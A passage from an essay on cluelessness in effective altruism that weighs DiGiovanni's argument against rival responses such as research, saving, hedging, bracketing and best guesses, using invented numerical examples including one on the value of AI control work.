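If DiGiovanni is right, impartial altruism doesn't rank work on AI control above, below or equal to doing something else. If two programmes were equally good and one of them then also saved a child for certain, that one would become better. But suppose a programme's expected value ranges from a loss of 1 billion lives to a gain of 2 billion. If it also saves one child, the range shifts by a single life and still includes both losses and gains, so the programme is still neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

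DiGiovanni's argument gives someone no more reason to stop AI safety work than to continue it, because stopping also affects the distant future in ways she can't evaluate. Other moral reasons still apply, so she can keep her promises, tell the truth, show compassion to people near her and look after her family, as long as she doesn't claim that these acts make the whole future better.

A programme that is definitely better than doing nothing may still not be better than one that might do harm. Suppose a donor's set contains two functions. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both. A cautious programme is worth 1 on both, and a bold one is worth −5 on the first and 10 on the second. The cautious programme beats doing nothing, and the bold one doesn't. But the cautious programme doesn't beat the bold one, because it is worse on the second function. Impartial altruism would rule out doing nothing, but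 it wouldn't determine which programme the donor should choose. Finding an intervention that is certain to do some good therefore may not be enough to produce a recommendation.

### How much narrower the ranges would have to be

The empirical premise doesn't require us to know everything. In a discussion headed *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you're aware of?*, DiGiovanni explains that a positive verdict can be robust even if the range of possible results is very wide, as long as the verdict doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about how to allow for what we haven't thought of. A programme whose value ranged from 1 to 1,000 would meet this standard because the whole range is positive.

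Varying one input in each pair of cases until the total becomes positive shows how far the AI control example is from passing. If that input is a change in probability, the probability of the "other" outcomes also changes, so that all the changes still sum to zero.

| Input | DiGiovanni's range | The total is positive if the input is | Share of the range to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans (first pair) | 0.2 to 2 | above 1.42 | 68% |
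| Change in the probability of rogue AI (second pair) | −0.020 to +0.010 | below −0.004 | 47% |
| Change in the probability of benevolent humans (third pair) | −0.005 to +0.010 | above +0.00075 | 38% |

On the figures in the second pair, control research must cut the probability of rogue AI by more than 0.4 percentage points for the total to be positive. A single researcher would change every probability by far less than any figure in these tables, but dividing all the changes by a million would not change the sign of the total.

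These calculations are generous, because they treat all the other inputs as known. If we instead assume that we know exactly how the work changes the probabilities, using the changes in the first pair, but let all four values lie anywhere in their ranges, the total runs from −0.0203 to +0.0336. Fixing any one value at its most favourable point isn't enough to make the total always positive. Narrowing two ranges would be enough, because if rogue AI is worth at most 0.5 (which halves its range) and benevolent humans are worth at least 1.25 (which excludes 58% of theirs), the total can't fall below +0.0002.

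A similar problem remains if we know the values but not the probabilities. The first case in the first pair has favourable values and a 0.001 rise in the chance of malevolent humans. If we keep both but let the changes for rogue AI and benevolent humans lie anywhere in their ranges, the total runs from −0.0242 to +0.0268. To be sure it is positive, we would have to know that the work makes benevolent humans more likely by over 0.71 percentage points, which excludes 81% of the range for benevolent humans. The requirement is so strict because rogue AI has a higher value here than the "other" outcomes (0.7 against 0), so work that merely replaced rogue AI with those outcomes would do harm.

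DiGiovanni's example may look worse than it is because he makes the simplifying assumption that the values of the outcomes are independent. This allows the best future under rogue AI to be compared with the worst future under benevolent humans. But some of the same facts probably affect both. If digital minds can live happy lives, for instance, that could make either future much better. If all the probability taken from rogue AI went to benevolent humans, the work would do good whenever the future under benevolent humans was the better of the two. Taken separately, his ranges let the value of that future minus the value of the one under rogue AI lie anywhere from −0.8 to +2, and only 29% of that range is negative. Someone could be very unsure how good either future would be and still have reasons to think that the one under benevolent humans would be better.

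That reasoning helps less if half the probability goes elsewhere, as it does in the first pair. With that pair's values for malevolent humans and other outcomes, a future under benevolent humans would have to be slightly more than twice as good as one under rogue AI. A donor would need to know which futures the work makes more likely, as well as which it makes less likely, and AI control researchers have little evidence about this.

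The example doesn't establish the empirical premise for every pair of acts. DiGiovanni expects the same problems to arise for other interventions, because they all have effects that we understand only coarsely or haven't thought of. But the problems could be much smaller for some interventions than for others. For asteroid detection, most of the doubt is about whether human survival is the better outcome, which depends partly on whether other intelligent beings would settle space in our place.

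## The case for research, saving, hedging or near-term good instead

A donor who can't tell whether a programme would help or harm the distant future has other options. She could fund research, save the money for people who will know more later, or try to make future decision-makers wiser. She could also combine programmes so that one offsets the harm another might do, or set aside the effects she can't weigh and do good in the near term.

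### Research and saving

Greaves and MacAskill discuss research and saving as "meta" options, which let better-informed people, who may include the donor, choose a direct programme later.

An invented example shows why research is attractive. Suppose a programme gains 10 units of value if it works and loses 10 if it backfires, and the donor's credence that it works runs from 40% to 60%. Its expected value then runs from −2 to +2, so she can't say whether to fund it. If a study could reveal whether the programme would work, she would fund it only if the answer was yes. Before subtracting the study's cost, the expected value of commissioning it and acting on the result is positive across her whole range of credences, running from 4 to 6.

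The study needn't be perfect. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, the value of following it ranges from 2 to 4. At 60% accuracy the bottom of the range falls to zero, and below 60% it is negative, which leaves the donor as unsure as she was before the study. Since nobody can check a forecast about the next million years, she may not know whether a study is more than 60% accurate.

Saving gives successors more money and more time to learn. A fund that grows by 5% a year is worth about 11.5 times as much after 50 years. But the longtermist argument from persistent states assumes that the world may soon enter such a state, after which money might change very little. If the opportunity to influence the outcome has a 2% chance of disappearing each year, the fund's expected value after 50 years, counting only cases where the opportunity remains, is 4.2 times the original sum. If the chance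 is 5%, it is 0.9 times.

DiGiovanni objects that research and saving have side effects too. Other donors may copy someone who saves, and so fail to fund an urgent and very valuable programme. Someone who spends her free time studying which interventions are robust may become preoccupied with a few of them and choose a worse one than she otherwise would have. These effects look trivial beside the intended benefit, but DiGiovanni thinks we give intended effects too much weight. In the example above, even a perfect study was worth only between 4 and 6, so a side effect worth anything from −5 to +5 would widen that range to between −1 and +11.

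He also points out that the donor has to judge by her own evidence. Her successors may find a programme that looks good on their evidence, but she is deciding now and needs reason to think that enabling them is good on balance. This part of his objection seems weaker, because she should usually trust her successors' judgement over her own if they share her values and know everything she knows and more. She has less reason to trust them if the money might pass to people with other values, or if they have learned about a programme's benefits but not its dangers.

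### Wisdom and influence

A donor could try to make successors wiser and more cooperative instead of leaving them more money or information. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) considers activities that seem likely to do good across many scenarios, such as philosophical inquiry and encouraging institutions that benefit everyone involved. In *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects*, Wiblin (2016) likewise recommends promoting peace and wisdom, along with targeted work on existential risk.

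Tomasik asks what an effective altruist could have done in 1800. She couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons or computers, but she might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, good institutions and wisdom would be important. Promoting them may have been close to the best thing she could do, so doing the same may be among our best options today. He adds that people with unusual values may be more wary of this approach, though he finds it plausible that every value system would gain in expectation from a more cooperative and reflective population.

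DiGiovanni thinks this is weak evidence. Over the past two centuries, human welfare depended mostly on social and economic forces acting on people whose biology hardly changed. On a cosmic scale, the result might depend on how superintelligent AI systems settle space, and the period since 1800 is a poor guide to that. Even over those two centuries the record is mixed, because stable societies built factory farms and utopian philosophy inspired some dictators. How good the record looks also depends on the goal. Philosophical reflection did well if the aim was to improve human lives, but someone in 1800 who wanted to save immortal souls would have regarded modern philosophy as a disaster.

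The altruist of 1800 is also imaginary, and Tomasik chose her guesses knowing how things turned out. She might instead have tried to spread her religion, like Greaves and MacAskill's medieval altruists.

A supporter of Tomasik could answer that weak evidence is better than none, and it would be enough if everything else were evenly balanced. But if promoting wisdom could also do a great deal of good or harm in other ways, a little evidence in its favour doesn't show whether its overall effect would be good or bad.

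Some altruists would rather gain influence for people who share their values. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear what that requires, since lasting influence could depend on access to advanced AI, sway over governments, bargaining power or protection from disasters, and increasing one of these might reduce another. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might spread liberal democratic values but also increase the risk that the AI is misaligned.

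### Hedging

A donor who can't find one safe programme may be able to combine several into a safe portfolio. St Jules (2020), in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, argues that a portfolio of interventions can sometimes look good in expectation on every worldview (combination of empirical and ethical beliefs) we find plausible, even if each intervention looks harmful on one of them. He thinks such a portfolio can sometimes be better than doing nothing when no single intervention is, and so reduce complex cluelessness.

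The table gives an illustration with two programmes, A and B.

| Use of the money | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| All to B | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Half to each | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose only cases 1 and 2 are possible, and the donor's credence in case 1 runs from 10% to 90%. The expected value of either programme could then be positive or negative. If she gives half her money to each, she gains 1 in both cases, so she doesn't need to know which is true. Any split that gives A between a quarter and three quarters of the money does some good in both cases. This works because the gains are larger than the losses. If each programme gained 3 in one case and lost 3 in the other, no split would do good in both.

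Hedging is useful only when the columns are rival possibilities. They could instead be effects that would both happen, such as one on people and one on animals. If the donor could then add them on one scale, A would be worth +2 and she wouldn't need B.

For instance, a donor who worries about the effect of bed nets on population could also support a family planning charity. In the right proportions, the two donations might leave the population roughly unchanged while still saving children and helping women who want smaller families.

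The best split depends on whether the donor balances her own donations or everyone's combined. Suppose other donors have given $90 to A and $10 to B, and the figures in the table are per dollar. Their donations gain 260 in case 1 and lose 60 in case 2. If our donor splits $50 evenly, she adds 50 in each case, which still leaves a combined loss of 10 in case 2. If she gives it all to B, the combined donations gain 210 in case 1 and 90 in case 2, but her own donation does harm in case 1, where it lowers the total by 50.

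The main weakness of hedging is that a donor can't hedge against a danger she hasn't thought of. Suppose we add case 3, in which both programmes do harm and so does every split between them. For example, bed nets and family planning could both weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. If the donor is aware of case 3, she could look for a third programme that gains 3 in that case and loses 1 in the others. Giving a third of her money to each programme would then gain a third of a unit in every case.

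The even split can still be worthwhile despite an unknown danger. With the figures in the table, its expected value is positive if the probability of case 3 is below 50%. If the loss in case 3 is 10 instead of 1, however, a probability of just over 9% is enough to make it negative. The donor doesn't have to judge between cases 1 and 2, but she still has to estimate how likely and how bad the unforeseen cases are. DiGiovanni adds that funding wiser successors is an unreliable hedge against a risky programme, because the damage may be irreversible by the time they know how to repair it.

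### Bracketing

The donor could also leave out of her decision the effects she can't weigh. Many people find this natural, and Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop it into a formal theory of choice. They begin with a list of beneficiaries and the value that each possible outcome has for each of them. For any group G of beneficiaries and any probability function P in the donor's set, the expected value of act a is

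**V(a, G, P) = Σ_w P(w given a) × (total value of outcome w for the members of G)**

One act is determinately better than another for a group if its expected value is at least as high on every function in the set and higher on at least one. If the two acts are equal on every function, the comparison is also determinate. If each act has the higher expected value on some functions, the donor is clueless about that group. Kollin and colleagues offer two ways to proceed.

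- **Bottom-up bracketing:** drop each beneficiary about whom the donor is clueless, then compare the acts by their total expected value for the rest.
- **Top-down bracketing:** find every group for which the comparison is determinate and which isn't part of a larger such group. Choose an act over its rival if it is at least as good for all these groups and better for at least one.

They apply both to Mogensen's choice between bed nets and granting a wish. Suppose nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to a sick child. The future counts as a single beneficiary, worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anything from 20% to 80% if she buys nets.

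| Beneficiary | Nets | Wish | Nets minus wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Sick child | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The future | −70 to +20 | 5 | −75 to +15 |
| Total | −60 to +30 | 6 | −66 to +24 |

The total could come out either way, so the maximality rule permits both donations. On either kind of bracketing, the donor sets the future aside and keeps the two children, for whom nets are better by 9. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30% instead of 20%. Nets are then never better for the future than the wish, so by their own definition the future counts as a reason for the wish, and the example fails.)

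Kollin and colleagues think bracketing tends to favour near-term causes, because we can usually compare acts by their effects on some people in the near future, but usually not by their effects on people in the far future. Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* supports a similar focus for different reasons. Vinding is sceptical that we are clueless, but argues that even people who think we are can work to reduce suffering, guided by virtues or by consequentialist views that avoid the problem.

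A donor who uses bracketing can still consider effects that aren't immediate. If children saved from malaria grow up to eat meat, the suffering of farmed animals may count against bed nets. If AI might kill the recipients of those nets within a few years, they have an interest in preventing that, but the donor would still need to know whether a particular programme makes it less likely.

Top-down and bottom-up bracketing can disagree. Suppose act a gives 1 unit to Ann and 10 units to either Ben or Cara, depending on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Act b gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing under a. Act b is certain to produce 20 units in total, and a only 11. But the donor is clueless about which act is better for Ben and which is better for Cara, so on bottom-up bracketing she considers only Ann and chooses a. Kollin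 and colleagues prefer the top-down version because it avoids this result.

They also admit that both versions can rank three options in a circle, as these figures from their paper show.

| Comparison | Difference for person 1 | Difference for person 2 | Who counts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a minus b | +1 | −18 to +8 | Person 1 | a |
| b minus c | +1 | −18 to +10 | Person 1 | b |
| c minus a | −2 | +8 to +10 | Both | c |

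Someone with such a ranking might pay to trade round the circle and end up with something worse than she started with. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues first exclude any plan that ordinary consequentialism would rule out, and bracket only when choosing among the rest. They suspect that their method may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information that seems clearly worth having. A donor who sets the far future aside might therefore never fund the research that would let her take it into account.

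### How the grouping changes the verdict

The most serious objection is that the verdict depends on how we divide up the effects. In the bed net example, the child saved from malaria may become an ancestor of many of the future people affected by the donation, so we could treat her and the future as one beneficiary.

| Grouping | Set aside | Kept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | The future (−75 to +15) | Child at risk of malaria (+10), sick child (−1) | Nets, by 9 |
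| Child at risk of malaria joined with the future | Both together (−65 to +25) | Sick child (−1) | Wish, by 1 |

The donations have the same effects in both rows. DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, has raised a similar worry about separating out a single long-run effect. A donor could be confident that nets raise extinction risk, making one possible future with an astronomical number of happy lives less likely, and be clueless about everything else. If she brackets everything else, she has a strong reason not to buy nets.

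The obvious way to avoid choosing groups arbitrarily is to treat each person as a separate beneficiary. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends this approach. Aldred and Tremlett report that the essay shared second place in the contest on cluelessness. On this view, we assess how each act affects a person's whole life before adding people together, which rules out grouping the child with the future. The essay also defends choosing act a in the example of Ann, Ben and Cara, because Ann could object to act b while neither of the others has a reason to prefer either act. But an altruist who chooses act a gives up 9 units of welfare for certain, which is hard to accept if her aim is to do as much good as possible.

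Treating people separately causes a problem when an act changes who will exist. Replying to Impartial Partially, Clifton imagines Alice, who will live happily if we choose one act and will never exist if we choose the other. If non-existence counts as zero welfare, Alice gives us a reason to choose the first act. But vast numbers of other possible people also give us reasons for one act or the other, and when we add up all these reasons we are clueless again. Impartial Partially doubts that people who never exist have any level of welfare, but accepts that a possible person who would suffer terribly gives us a reason not to create her, so some choices remain indeterminate.

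Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing acts by their effects on regions of space and time instead of on people. We may be unable to say which act makes a given region better next century, whoever lives there, so we can set the whole region aside. This could give clearer advice, but Clifton concedes that regions don't seem to matter morally. The proposal also leaves open how finely to divide space and time.

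Even with a satisfactory grouping, DiGiovanni doubts that bracketing gives altruists the kind of reason they want. He still cares about the effects he has set aside, and thinks they give him reasons on both sides that he can't weigh. Impartial Partially replies that we don't worry about this in ordinary cases of risk. If an act saves a life but also has a well-supported 50% chance of an enormous long-run benefit and a 50% chance of an equally enormous harm, we would still think it urgent to save the life. But there the long-run effects cancel in expectation, so the act has positive expected value overall. A donor who buys nets because she has bracketed the future can't claim this, since the nets' total expected value may still be negative.

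## Whether unknown effects cancel out and a best guess is enough

A donor who brackets the far future leaves it out of her decision. Many of DiGiovanni's critics think she doesn't need to, because she can still make a best guess about an act's total effect and choose on that basis, no matter how thin her evidence is.

Several of them made this case in August 2026, in an essay contest on DiGiovanni's argument held by the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The call for entries, PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026), lists a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a genuinely original solution. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges didn't award the prize and that it remains open.

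### The symmetry argument

The simplest defence of relying on a best guess is that effects nobody has thought of don't favour one act over another, so they cancel in expectation and we can compare acts by the effects we know about.

Michael Dickens offers an analogy in which Alice has two hidden piles of objects and asks him which is heavier. He can think of weak reasons for either answer. Alice is right-handed, which might favour the right pile, but English speakers tend to think from left to right, which might favour the left. The piles almost certainly differ in weight, yet he finds it reasonable to expect no difference on average.

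DiGiovanni agrees that someone with exactly as much reason to expect a gain of any given size as a loss of that size should expect a net effect of zero. But he argues that donors are not in this position, because each unforeseen harm or benefit they discover is evidence about what else they have missed.

An invented example shows how this upsets the balance. Suppose a programme has ten hidden effects, each worth +1 or −1. A donor thinks it equally likely that eight are good and two are bad, or the reverse, so the expected total is zero. She then discovers one of the effects, and it is harmful.

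- If she came across it at random, she was four times as likely to find a harm if most of the effects are bad. She should now be 80% confident that they are, so the ten effects are worth 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × 6 = −3.6.
- If she was looking only for harms, she would have found one either way. Her credence should stay at 50%, and the ten effects are still worth zero.

If the programme's known benefits are worth 2, its total value is −1.6 in the first case and +2 in the second. She should fund it only if her credence that she found the harm at random is below about 56%, and she has hardly any evidence about whether she did.

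The symmetry argument therefore works when we have no specific information, as with the old lady crossing the road. For most programmes we have some, so zero is no longer the obvious estimate of their unknown effects. A donor could still make a best guess, but would have to defend it without appealing to symmetry.

### Doing better than chance

A donor could admit that her judgement is poor and still think it is better than tossing a coin. Suppose she gains 1 unit when she is right about a programme and loses 1 when she is wrong. If she is right 51% of the time, her expected gain is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 units per programme. With trillions of lives at stake, even that small advantage would matter a great deal.

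The advantage disappears if a mistake does slightly more harm than a success does good. If it does 10% more, the average result is 0.51 − (0.49 × 1.1) = −0.029. She would then have to be right more than 52.4% of the time to do more good than harm on average.

A small advantage is also less dependable for long-term programmes than in a casino. Someone who made 10,000 independent even-money bets, each with a 51% chance of winning, would have about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. But long-term programmes often rely on the same assumption, for instance that human survival is good, and if that is wrong, many of them fail together.

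The more basic problem is that the 51% may be unjustified. DiGiovanni argues that nothing shows our judgements are that accurate about an act's total effect on everyone, at all times. We have very weak evidence about the mechanisms that matter most, and people keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions. Our judgements could even be worse than chance if the same bias affects most of them. If the donor's accuracy might be anything from 45% to 55%, her expected result could be anything from −0.1 to +0.1, even when mistakes do no more harm than successes do good.

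Dickens replies that predictability is a matter of degree, running from dice rolls through geopolitics to the far future. Geopolitical forecasters can't list every possibility either, and next year will differ from previous years in many ways, but we still treat their past success as evidence that they will do well. He sees no point at which this reasoning must stop applying, though it gets weaker toward the far future.

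Dickens also thinks DiGiovanni's argument would undermine everyday decisions. DiGiovanni says we can be confident that a sandwich won't kill us, because we understand how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches safely. Dickens answers that a danger nobody has conceived of is, by definition, missing from our understanding of food, and that we have never eaten this particular sandwich. If we can still make the leap to concluding that the sandwich is safe, he thinks, we can make a similar leap about the far future. He concedes that nobody has a formal account of how such leaps are justified.

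Buhler (2026) makes a more cautious version of this point in *The Train to Arbitraryland*. He says it is unclear where to draw the line between problems we understand well enough to trust a best guess and problems where we should suspend judgement. He calls his critique "soft" and targets only the most radical version of DiGiovanni's conclusion, which he thinks fails in at least some contrived situations.

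DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree, which seems to be enough for his argument. There is no exact distance at which a road sign becomes unreadable, but nobody can read one from ten miles away. Dickens gives good reasons to think that forecasting skill declines gradually, and so might not vanish entirely. But for the better-than-chance argument to work, the remaining skill must also be large enough to make up for any extra harm from mistakes.

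### Fragile credences

In an earlier essay on the Forum, Gregory Lewis accepts that some of our credences are shaky but proposes that we keep using a single number for each. His example is the claim that economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future. He calls his credence in this claim fragile because he expects his estimate to change if he thinks about it for an hour, a week or a decade, though most of his uncertainty would remain. Since the question matters so much, he thinks we should spend more time on it and less on refining estimates of how many children a charity saves.

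An example with invented figures shows why a fragile credence is worth investigating. Suppose growth is worth +100 if it is good for the long run and −100 if it is bad, and the donor's credence that it is good is 52%, so supporting it has an expected value of 4. Suppose she also expects a year of study to move her credence to either 70% or 34%, with equal probability. She would support growth at 70%, for an expected gain of 40, and do nothing at 34%, avoiding an expected loss of 32. Studying first is therefore worth 20, which is 16 more than acting now. If no study could change her credence, research would be worth nothing.

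A critic of Lewis's essay doubted that such research would affect many donations. The critic argued that if a donor learned that bed nets do most of their good by promoting growth, she should look for a programme designed to promote growth, and it would be a strange coincidence if that turned out to be bed nets. This is a fair point about evaluating near-term charities, but research could still help her choose between programmes aimed at the long run.

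West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as a shortage of time to compute. Someone may know the relevant facts without having worked out everything they imply. He argues that on this model we can estimate how much we are likely to be missing and use that to decide how long to keep deliberating. The model suits a donor who hasn't finished thinking, but is less helpful for facts that nobody has discovered.

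Lewis's proposal is good advice about what to study, but it doesn't show that the donor is justified in starting from 52%. Another donor with the same evidence might start from 48% and so oppose the growth programme that the first supports. Both should do more research, but Lewis himself expects most of the uncertainty to remain afterwards, so at some point each has to act on a probability she can't show to be more reasonable than the other's.

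### When a little evidence doesn't settle the matter

As we saw, saving one extra child doesn't settle whether a programme is worth funding if its expected value could be a large loss or a large gain. If the expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −5 to +8, adding 0.1 makes the range −4.9 to +8.1, which still includes both losses and gains. When neither of two options is better, and slightly improving one doesn't change that, they are incomparable rather than equal.

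DiGiovanni thinks weak evidence should have just as little effect. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Suppose someone takes this into account but still can't tell whether a pause would reduce the risk of extinction. He thinks a rise to 40,000 signatures shouldn't change that.

Dickens disagrees. If the letter gained signatures faster than he expected, he would have learned something, and his credence should move a little. He admits that he might waver about a pause both before and after, but he says this is because each bit of further thought moves his credence more than 6,000 signatures do. A commenter on his essay replied with a variation on Alice's piles, in which a light wind blows some dust from one pile to the other. Anyone who then bets on the pile that gained dust is assuming that the earlier evidence about the piles balanced exactly.

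Vinding (2026) tries to avoid both extremes in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. He objects to the maximality rule because a single probability function can block a conclusion that all the others support. He imagines an act whose expected effect ranges, depending on the probability function, from adding a nanosecond of torture to saving a whole group of people from being tortured for life. The rule permits us to do nothing instead.

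He suggests that one act can be better than another to some degree. One simple measure, which he doesn't firmly endorse, divides the distance between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges by half the ranges' combined width. Doing nothing has a value of exactly zero, so the programme in our example scores 1.5 / 6.5, or 0.23. Small improvements count, since adding 0.1 to the programme's value raises the score to 0.25.

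Clifton, one of the judges, objected that adding the same background event to two acts can reverse the measure's ranking of them. Vinding himself gave an example using four probability functions.

| Option | Expected value on each function | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| A plus the background event | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
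| B plus the background event | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

A ranks above B at first, but B ranks above A once we include an event that happens whichever act we choose. Vinding thinks this reversal may be acceptable, since a donor might care about the range of total outcomes and not just the difference she makes. But the reversal is hard to accept for someone choosing a donation, because the universe is full of background events that she can't affect.

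DiGiovanni sees no reason to think the best case for a long-term programme is either further from zero or closer to it than the worst case is. If he is right, the midpoint could be on either side of zero, and the donor is clueless again. Vinding concedes that this can happen, but expects it much less often than under the maximality rule. His strongest point is that a single function shouldn't be enough to block a conclusion that all the others support. DiGiovanni's AI control example doesn't depend on a single function, though, because the unfavourable cases fill a large part of several ranges.

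### Money pumps

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argued in 2022 that people who treat options as incomparable can end up worse off by their own standards. His argument uses a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lead to a guaranteed loss.

Suppose the donor starts with a guaranteed good worth 0.1. She can exchange it for the programme worth −5 to +8, and later give up the programme and get nothing in return.

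| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The certain good (0.1) | The programme (−5 to +8) | −5.1 to +7.9 |
| 2 | The programme (−5 to +8) | Nothing (0) | −8 to +5 |
| Both together | The certain good (0.1) | Nothing (0) | −0.1 |

Neither trade is worse on every probability function, so the maximality rule permits each. Yet together they leave her 0.1 worse off on every function. Someone who gave the programme a single expected value would not make both trades. She would refuse the second if that value was above 0.1 and the first if it was below.

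The rule doesn't force the donor to make either trade. She can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than something she has already given up, so she would keep the programme after the first trade. Gustafsson rules out this policy by assuming separability, the principle that what it is rational to do now depends only on what could still happen and not on past choices. Critics reject separability and accept that two people with the same choice and the same beliefs may have to act differently because one of them turned down a better offer yesterday.

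Letting past decisions constrain later ones is a little odd, but it doesn't seem irrational, since people often do it. The money pump shows that a donor with incomparable options needs a policy that covers a series of choices, but not that she must settle on a single number.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

Caspar Hare presented another argument from coherence in 2010, which doesn't involve a series of trades. Suppose programmes A and B are incomparable. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes contains a grant for A and which a grant for B, then adds a dollar to the left envelope. It seems a donor choosing between them should take the left one, since it gives her the same chance of each grant as the right one, plus a dollar. But she knows that if she looked inside the envelopes, she would no longer prefer the left one. She would find either A and a dollar against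 B, or B and a dollar against A, and a dollar isn't enough to decide between them.

She therefore has to give up one of two attractive ideas. One is that she should take the envelope with the extra dollar. The other is that she shouldn't hold a preference if she knows she would lose it with more information. People whose options are all comparable never have to make this choice. Tarsney and colleagues (2025) derive a related conflict from the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.

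A defender of incomparability can answer that deferring to a better-informed self makes sense only when that self has a preference, and that a self who merely lacks one isn't recommending the right envelope. This answer is somewhat awkward for DiGiovanni, because his normative premise is framed in terms of what an idealised version of ourselves would conclude, but he says his argument doesn't strictly require a principle of deference.

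Coherence may also be too much to demand of decision rules. Afonso (2026), in *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, argues that no procedure for deciding under unawareness as DiGiovanni describes it can have all of a small set of arguably commonsensical properties. He concedes that we can't assume all options are comparable, because sets of gambles may not be.

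Even if coherence did require the donor to settle on a single number, it wouldn't determine which one. An optimist who is 90% sure that AI safety work helps and a pessimist who is 90% sure that it does harm are both immune to money pumps, so these arguments give her a reason to have a best guess without giving her a reason to trust it.

### Ruling out acts that are never best

In the winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts imprecise credences and tries to get advice out of them. Thornley points out that some acts are not best under any probability function. One is option C in the earlier comparison of decision rules, which was worth 4 under both functions, while A was worth 10 under one and 0 under the other, and B the reverse. The maximality rule permitted C. But a donor could toss a coin between A and B, which is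 worth 5 under both functions and so beats C. She therefore has a justified preference for the coin toss over C, and DiGiovanni's claim that impartial altruists never have justified preferences is false.

Thornley advises donors to avoid acts that are never best and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one function. If several qualify, he would usually pick the one that is best by the credences he would give if forced to name a number. In practice, the donor then acts on something like her best guess.

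It is difficult to tell which acts are never best. Thornley proposed comparing an act with its nearest neighbours. It is hard to imagine that any amount of reflection would show a $5.00 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so he concluded that $5.00 is never best. A commenter pointed out that this shows only that $5.00 isn't better than both its neighbours, not that it is worse than either. Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work and that his replacement for it is much harder to apply. He also accepted that he may have overstated his claim that his rule takes us almost back to where we began. Under ordinary expected value, a donor must choose what is best on her own credences, while his rule requires only that the act be best on some reasonable credences.

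Clifton calls the argument neat, but thinks that being best under one function is very weak support for an act that might be terrible under another. He is also reluctant to say that the donor must prefer the coin toss, because once the coin lands she has either A or B, and neither is better than C. This is the same conflict as in Hare's envelopes. Thornley has probably shown that DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't hold for every possible choice, but he hasn't yet given donors a reliable way to use this result when comparing real programmes.

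### Rejecting the normative premise

Other entrants challenged the premise that a justified preference requires some reason to expect higher total value. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a list of selected entries, includes one by the philosopher Nicholaos Jones, who questions whether impartiality requires us to consider every possible consequence. We call a judge impartial if she is competent, diligent and free from bias, even though she considers only the case in front of her. Jones argues that DiGiovanni hasn't given enough reason to prefer his account of impartiality to others, but doesn't claim to have shown that DiGiovanni's premise is false.

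Marc Moffett, another philosopher, argues that a choice can be arbitrary and still be purely altruistic. An altruist who knows that two acts are equally good can toss a coin to choose one, then do it for the sake of the good it will do. Moffett thinks the same is true of someone who has considered all the evidence she can get and still can't compare the acts, though he concedes that her choice between them is arbitrary. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges found his essay particularly well argued but less relevant to action.

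Both replies show that a donor can act from good motives without knowing which act is better. But to choose a programme that is predictably good, she needs a reason to expect a better future from it than from another, and neither reply gives her that reason.

### Ignoring the problem

A last response is to act as if the argument were wrong. If it is right, the donor can't use impartial altruism to decide what to do, so she seems to lose nothing by following her best guess. That guess may do a lot of good if the argument is wrong.

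DiGiovanni answers that the donor can lose something by ignoring his argument, because other moral reasons still apply. Suppose she could exaggerate a danger to raise money for a programme that seems likely to help the far future. If she should give her best guess no weight, she has no impartial reason to exaggerate, but she still has a good moral reason not to.

Toby Crisford, who was also on the shortlist, finds this convincing but still defends ignoring the problem. In his example, a box holds 100 balls, each red or blue, and someone with no other knowledge has seen 99 of them, all red. If she began by favouring simple patterns, she should be over 99% confident that the last ball is red. If she began by treating every arrangement of colours as equally likely, she should be only 50% confident, because two arrangements remain possible. Crisford thinks she may have no evidence for either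 starting point, but can act as if the first were correct because only that one allows her to learn from what she sees.

Crisford suggests a similar assumption for donors. Before looking at the evidence, they should assume that the difference in total value between two available acts is usually small, no larger than the range of welfare one person might experience. Well-measured effects, such as the number of children saved from malaria, could still change their estimates a great deal, but speculative arguments about the far future would hardly change them. He concedes that we may choose this starting point rather than discover it.

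His approach would help someone who wants to buy bed nets, but it would help longtermists much less, since their case begins from the claim that some acts make an enormous difference. A few long-term programmes, such as asteroid detection, might still have good enough evidence, but the donor would set most of them aside for the same reason that she set aside the arguments against bed nets.

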